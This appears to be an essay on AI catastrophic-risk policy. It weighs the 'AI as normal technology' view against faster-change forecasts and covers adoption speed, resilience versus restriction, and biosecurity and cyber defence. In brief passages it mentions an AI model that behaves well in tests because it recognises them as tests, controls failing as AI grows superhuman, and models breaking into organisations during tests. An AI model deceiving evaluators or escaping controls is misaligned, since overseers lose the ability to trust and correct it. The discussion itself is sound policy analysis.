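Uncertainty about a probability doesn't make it tiny. Suppose somebody gives equal weight to a forecast of 1% and a forecast of one in a million. The average is about 0.5%, and it is still 0.1% if the higher forecast gets only 10% of the weight. To reach a tiny probability, they would have to be almost sure that the higher forecast is wrong, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has good enough evidence for that confidence. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the weights are guesses too, but that objection is much weaker than showing that the risk is one in a trillion.

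Counting only people now alive also keeps speculation about future generations from dominating the budget. A one in a trillion chance of saving all 8 billion people saves 0.008 lives in expectation, worth $80,000 at the American value of a statistical life. Shulman and Thornley recommend that governments reason this way. They point out that one prominent argument based on future generations implies that people today should accept extreme sacrifices to reduce existential risk, and democratic governments can't make policy on that basis. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

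A single researcher or grant has only a small probability of preventing a catastrophe. The same is true of a single aircraft inspector, so airlines sensibly judge the inspection system as a whole.

### Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Attention, like money, is limited. AI already spreads false information, reproduces biases and produces fake pornography of real people, and some critics fear that talk of extinction makes these problems look trivial. *Big bang, low bar*, which defends discussing the larger risk, quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

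Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested one version of this charge on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Depending on the experiment, participants then judged whether AI could cause existential risks, immediate risks and benefits, how likely each was within ten years and how much it would matter.

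The headlines about extinction made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they slightly increased the belief that AI could cause such harms. In the second, participants rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, the only real hint that the headlines distracted people from those harms. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and they found no such effect in the larger third experiment. Every group in that experiment thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

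This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs in the next few minutes, but it can't show what years of such headlines do. The participants were paid volunteers from an online panel, balanced by sex and political views but not a random sample of either country. More importantly, the critics worry about legislators' time, research grants and newspaper space, which are limited even when people care equally about both problems.

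Belsunces Gonçalves argues that grand stories about general AI let investors and company founders present themselves as humanity's rightful guardians and dismiss regulation as obsolete, a criticism that no survey of readers could test. Jones's interview with Gilson supports part of this. In it, each AI company is described as reasoning that it should join the race because the race will continue anyway and it may be safer than its rivals. Companies can then use a warning about AI as a reason to build it. That is a good reason not to let them judge how dangerous their own products are. It doesn't make the danger less serious, and it applies equally to a company's assurances about bias.

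### Measures that help with both

Some measures address both present and future harms, which reduces the competition between them. An outside tester with access to a model can check both whether it rejects job applicants because of their names and whether it gives dangerous help with pathogens. A duty to report serious incidents would cover a chatbot that encouraged a teenager's suicide as well as an AI agent that broke into a hospital's systems. Hospitals that update their software are harder for both criminals and future AI agents to attack. Detecting outbreaks early is useful whether a virus came from an animal or a laboratory.

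The OpenAI Foundation intends to fund independent tests of AI models, stronger industry standards, research on safeguards for children, and preparation for both natural and AI-enabled outbreaks. It also owns a large stake in OpenAI, so testers it funds will have to show that they are independent of the company whose models they test. Public funding would avoid this conflict of interest.

Other measures serve mainly one purpose. A ban on fake pornography addresses a present harm but not rogue agents, and inspections to verify a pause in AI development would not reduce bias in hiring. Open models force governments to choose between these goals, because outside researchers can study them for bias much more easily than closed models, but anyone who wants help with a weapon can strip out their safeguards. A government can't make that choice without some view of how serious the catastrophic risk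 is.

### What weight do governments and the public give it?

AI risk has had political attention since 2023, when it came up in the White House, at 10 Downing Street and in the European Parliament, and Britain held an international summit on it. The laws and institutions that followed mostly collect information and require companies to manage their own risks.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and to report serious incidents. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic incident as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. This threshold is far below the 2022 tournament's,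 so legislators could pass the law without taking a position on extinction.

This spending is far below even the lower estimates based on Jones's work, and it is small compared with what nuclear states spend on their arsenals. Spending so little could be reasonable if there are few good measures to fund, but it is harder to justify if testing institutes and biosecurity programmes are short of staff whom a bigger public budget could train.

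Voters haven't pushed for much more attention to AI risk. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) find that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths and underestimate exponential growth. Concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Politicians may therefore find it easier to get money for AI testing by talking about those harms, and the same testers could also look for catastrophic ones.

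## Would it be better to treat AI as an ordinary technology?

Governments already use testing, incident reports and safety rules to manage cars, aircraft and medicines. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who criticize estimates of the probability of extinction, think AI needs much the same treatment and nothing more drastic. *AI as Normal Technology*, their long essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, offers a full alternative to the view that AI belongs in the same category as nuclear weapons.

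Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and they explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the word doesn't mean "mundane or predictable". By calling AI normal, they mean that it is a tool, that people can keep control of it without a technical breakthrough or drastic laws, and that its largest effects will take decades. They call this their median expectation and attach no probabilities to it. Someone could therefore agree with them about the most likely future and still want to prepare for a worse one.

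### Why change could take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI progress into three stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, and people change how they work to use the products. In slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives the example of language models, which companies built into AI code editors that individuals now use to make simple apps. A laboratory breakthrough speeds up only the first stage.

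Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier collected about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. More complex models can fail in ways that their testers miss. Epic, a medical-records company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that the doctor already suspected an infection.

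AI also learns more slowly when its mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself, because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but they took over two decades because they had to practise among people. In Cotra and Narayanan's debate *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra distinguishes the delay from waiting for data from the delay that may arise because people refuse to be test subjects.

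Even where mistakes do little harm, organisations change slowly. Electricity barely raised productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factories gained little from it until their owners redesigned them around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

### Power, misuse and misalignment

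Like Katja Grace, Narayanan and Kapoor think power matters more than intelligence. They define power as the ability to change one's surroundings, and point out that modern people have far more of it than their distant ancestors did, though their brains are much the same. They see AI as one more tool, so each improvement also strengthens the people who use it. They expect AI to become much more capable, but think people can stop a capable system from becoming a powerful one. Engineers already know many ways to do this, such as giving a program access only to what its task requires, or installing a "circuit breaker" that stops it when it passes a safety limit.

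They also doubt that "superintelligence" is a coherent idea, because intelligence has no single scale. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is the main reply from people who expect faster change. It answers that size has no single scale either, yet a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person, even though it's unclear whether a long, thin snake is.

On misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI model usually can't tell whether a request is harmful. A persuasive email to a company's employee might be marketing or the start of a fraud, and only the sender knows which. They therefore want the main defences to be placed where attacks arrive, such as in email filters and secure browsers. For biological weapons, they would screen people who try to buy the materials. The biosecurity experts who favoured screening DNA orders agreed with them about screening buyers, but also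 wanted stronger safeguards on the models.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle the matter. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then ruled out a collision. No measurement could rule out nuclear war in the same way. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't show that a speculative risk is small. If the measurements of YR4 had been likely to take until 2031, governments would have been wise to plan a way to deflect it in the meantime.

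Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the risk mainly because AI systems must prove reliable before people trust them with important work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would switch it off long before anyone let it run a factory. This safeguard works well against a system that misunderstands its instructions, but less well against one that behaves properly in tests because it recognises them as tests. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such deception an engineering problem, and note that developers can inspect a model's internals and use other AI systems to help catch it. Engineers haven't solved the problem yet, and METR's reviewers weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk.

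The argument about trust also assumes that people decide what an AI system can access, but the models that broke into real organisations during this year's tests had internet access because someone made a mistake.

### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to pursue resilience, which means preparing to limit harm whatever causes it. Many of the measures they list are familiar, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, technical experts in government and a healthy free press. They expect these to help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology.

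"AI as Normal Technology" rejects "nonproliferation", or limiting who can have powerful AI, for instance through licences, controls on chip exports or a ban on open models. It argues that this would fail because the knowledge needed to build such AI is already widespread and training costs keep falling, so enforcement would need more and more surveillance.

They also think restricting access to AI could make a catastrophe more likely. If a few companies supply all the AI, one flaw in a model exposes every service built on it, much as computer worms spread easily in the 2000s because so many machines ran Windows. Only those companies' staff would have the deep access that safety research needs. Defenders would lose tools that determined attackers could still build or steal. A government that relied on keeping AI contained might also neglect its other defences and be unprepared when somebody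 leaked a model.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people would use AI to attempt a certain kind of attack, that restriction would keep capable AI from all but 10 of them, and that resilience would stop 99% of attempts.

| Policy | Successful attacks | Successful attacks if the model leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Restriction only | 10 | 1,000 |
| Resilience only | 10 | 10 |
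| Both | 0.1 on average | 10 |

Resilience works far better after a leak, which is a strong point in its favour. It is enough on its own if the attacks are frauds, since ten successes would be a nuisance. But ten successful attempts to start a pandemic would be a disaster, so the case for adding some restriction is strong when attacks are that serious. The table leaves out Narayanan and Kapoor's main worry about restriction, which is that it may weaken the other defences. If restriction cut the success rate of those defences from 99% to 90%, the two policies together would allow one successful attack on average, and 100 after a leak.

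"AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that some of its proposals, such as open models and more competition, would spread power if AI is normal but would make a superintelligent AI harder to control. It recommends pursuing such measures cautiously for now and being ready to change course. That is reasonable for measures a government can reverse, but a government can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

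The essay also has a large gap. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI because it involves classified capabilities and needs its own analysis. They argue that nuclear power is a better comparison for civilian AI than nuclear weapons. Countries never raced to build unsafe reactors, because the harm from an accident falls mainly at home. But armed forces are among the organisations most likely to race, and AI Futures Project names them, governments and AI companies as the three adopters that matter most. In 2025 the American Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies.

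### How long is there to make repairs?

Timing pessimists agree with Narayanan and Kapoor on a good deal, including that policies should still work if the forecasts behind them are wrong. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* draws a similar lesson from military planning, where officials prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

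Even people with very early timelines accept much of the list. At a workshop in July 2025, researchers from both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. Kapoor, Narayanan and the main forecasters behind *AI 2027* then wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk. They agreed that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that no current AI should control critical systems on its own. They also wanted independent audits and more expertise in government.

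Resilience depends on having time to repair the damage when controls fail. In 2010, automated trading probably contributed to a sudden crash in American share prices, and regulators responded with new circuit breakers. They could do so because the crash left the markets and the regulators in place. Yoshua Bengio doubts that a superintelligent AI would allow us many such corrections, and the *AI 2027* forecasters expect every control except alignment to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI to get so far ahead of people who are using AI themselves.

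The disagreement over whether society could recover from a serious AI failure matters more than the date general AI arrives. Somebody who expects general AI in 2060 but thinks the first serious failure would be permanent should want stronger precautions than somebody who expects it in 2030 and thinks society could recover. Resilience can still help in the first case, because stockpiles, backup systems and isolated computer networks would slow a fast catastrophe, though perhaps not enough.

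### Has adoption been slow?

AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, although the most aggressive ones determine the pace of adoption. Hospitals may still lack a good AI tool for sepsis, but AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without involving their hospitals. In another survey, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures don't show how much those users relied on AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly object that a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan hasn't handed over the decision. But they expected safety concerns to keep AI out of such work for longer, and those concerns didn't stop individual doctors from using it on their own.

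AI companies' sales have also grown faster than superforecasters expected, yet Benjamin Todd found no large effect on economic output or employment. The history of electricity would suggest fast sales with little visible effect on output. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (from the newsletter How to Think About Technology, 2026) calls the adoption of generative AI so normal that it is boring.

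In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) offers an explanation. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time may always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, or it may fail unpredictably at any task 30% of the time. A business can safely use the first agent for the tasks it does well, but can't let the second do anything important unsupervised. The usual scores don't distinguish between the two, so Narayanan's team measured reliability separately. They found that it rose by only five or ten percentage points in about two years, while capability rose sharply.

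He also argues that faster coding changes less than people expect. Writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. If AI did that third instantly and changed nothing else, the engineer would be at most

1 ÷ (1 − ⅓) = 1.5

times as productive. The rest of the job is deciding what to build, and then testing it, maintaining it and answering for it.

Slow adoption is good evidence that AI won't abruptly replace most workers, but much weaker evidence that it won't cause a catastrophe. An economy changes when millions of firms reorganise, whereas a single laboratory could make a pathogen and a single careless company could release a dangerous agent, so the average speed of adoption hardly matters for these risks.

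### How much research can AI do?

AI companies adopt AI fastest because they have the newest models and face little regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI's role in AI research would probably grow gradually, without a single moment when AI begins to improve itself. In its reply, AI Futures Project agrees that the growth will be continuous but expects it to be very steep.

In 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and their collaborators tested how well AI agents do open-ended research (*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, AI as Normal Technology). They gave agents the research questions from two finished but unpublished AI papers by human teams, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive ideas but dropped them after testing them on poor data. They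 also gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and spent less than half of their budget for using AI models.

Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for taking one side of this debate, and they recruited collaborators who disagreed with them. Still, the result fits METR's finding that AI did badly when asked to design useful new tests.

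METR's study of Anthropic supports the other side. It suggests that AI alone had made the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast. To see what that might mean, suppose AI makes a share f of research 100 times as fast and leaves the rest alone. The whole then speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − f + f/100)

| Share of research that AI speeds up 100-fold | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 42% | 1.7 times |
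| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

Both sides can use this rule, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Kapoor and Narayanan use it to argue that the slowest part of research, such as good judgement or experiments in the real world, will limit the rest. But most of the gain comes from automating the last part of the work. Automating the first half of research only doubles its speed, while going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by more than five. A company could look normal for years and then speed up enormously when AI learned the last few skills, so modest effects so far are weak evidence that later effects will be modest.

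theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, a blog post, thinks the whole dispute comes down to whether AI will acquire those last skills, and expects that it will. Companies can pay people to record themselves doing any task AI can't yet do, and train the next model on the recordings. This is plausible for booking travel. It is much less plausible for scientific judgement, because a recording shows what a good researcher did but often not why.

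In some areas, AI has also progressed faster than the two camps jointly predicted in November 2025. They thought AI would not be able to discover new science independently by early 2029, and would not work alone for long periods until the strongest kind of general AI arrived. By the end of November 2026, people had used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and agents had completed software projects that would take a person weeks or months. Narayanan's distinction between checkable and open-ended work still holds, because mathematics and software are both easy to check.

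### Finding flaws and fixing them

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to help defenders in computer security, because an organisation can use it to find weaknesses in its own software before attackers do. Google, for example, added language models to the tools it uses to test open-source software.

But finding a flaw protects users only after someone writes a fix and they install it. Suppose AI raises the number of flaws found in a popular program from 20 a month to 200, and its maintainers can fix 50 a month. The list of unfixed flaws then grows by 150 a month, and attackers with similar AI can find many of them. AI can also help write the fixes, but a hospital still has to check that an update won't break its equipment.

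The autumn's rise in AI-assisted attacks suggests that this last step is a serious weakness, since Britain's cyber agency judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The defences existed, but many victims presumably hadn't put them in place. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on slow adoption to give society time to adapt to AI, but slow adoption also delays the defences they recommend. A hospital that takes two years to approve a new AI tool may take as long to replace its old software, while a criminal can use new tools without anyone's approval. Their advice to help defenders adopt AI is therefore sound, but it needs funding and deadlines.

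### What would change their minds?

Both sides can say what would disprove the view that AI is a normal technology. Kapoor and Narayanan, who hold this view, accept that it will have failed, or stopped being useful, if within the next decade companies develop and deploy AI that matches top people at virtually everything. They expect people to remain better than AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

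Narayanan and Kapoor's recent writing gives more attention to a possible break with the past. In July 2026 Narayanan said that their framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. He added that this alone would not put everyone out of work or cure cancer, because new treatments would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they were founding a research organisation, STABL. One of its four main tasks is to measure progress towards self-improving AI and give early warning. They still hold their position and consider resilience the most neglected defence, but they now think it is worth watching for the event most likely to overturn that position.

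| What to watch | Would favour the normal view | Would favour faster change |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended research by AI | Experts keep rejecting it | Experts regularly accept it |
| Speed of AI research | It levels off at two or three times the old pace | It keeps rising as AI does more of the work |
| Reliability of agents | It gains a few points a year | It soon matches careful professionals |
| High-stakes work | Institutions hand it over across decades | They hand over most of it within a few years |
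| Software flaws | Fixes keep up with discoveries | The backlog grows and attackers exploit it |
| Political forecasting and harmful persuasion | People using AI keep up with AI alone | AI alone does clearly better |

A jump in the speed of AI research would probably be the earliest warning sign, because it could come before any change in hospitals or law firms. It is also the hardest sign for outsiders to see, as the redactions in METR's study of Anthropic show. Both camps agree that a rapid gain in AI's abilities would be dangerous if it happened in secret, and they want the public to learn quickly about new capabilities and safety incidents.
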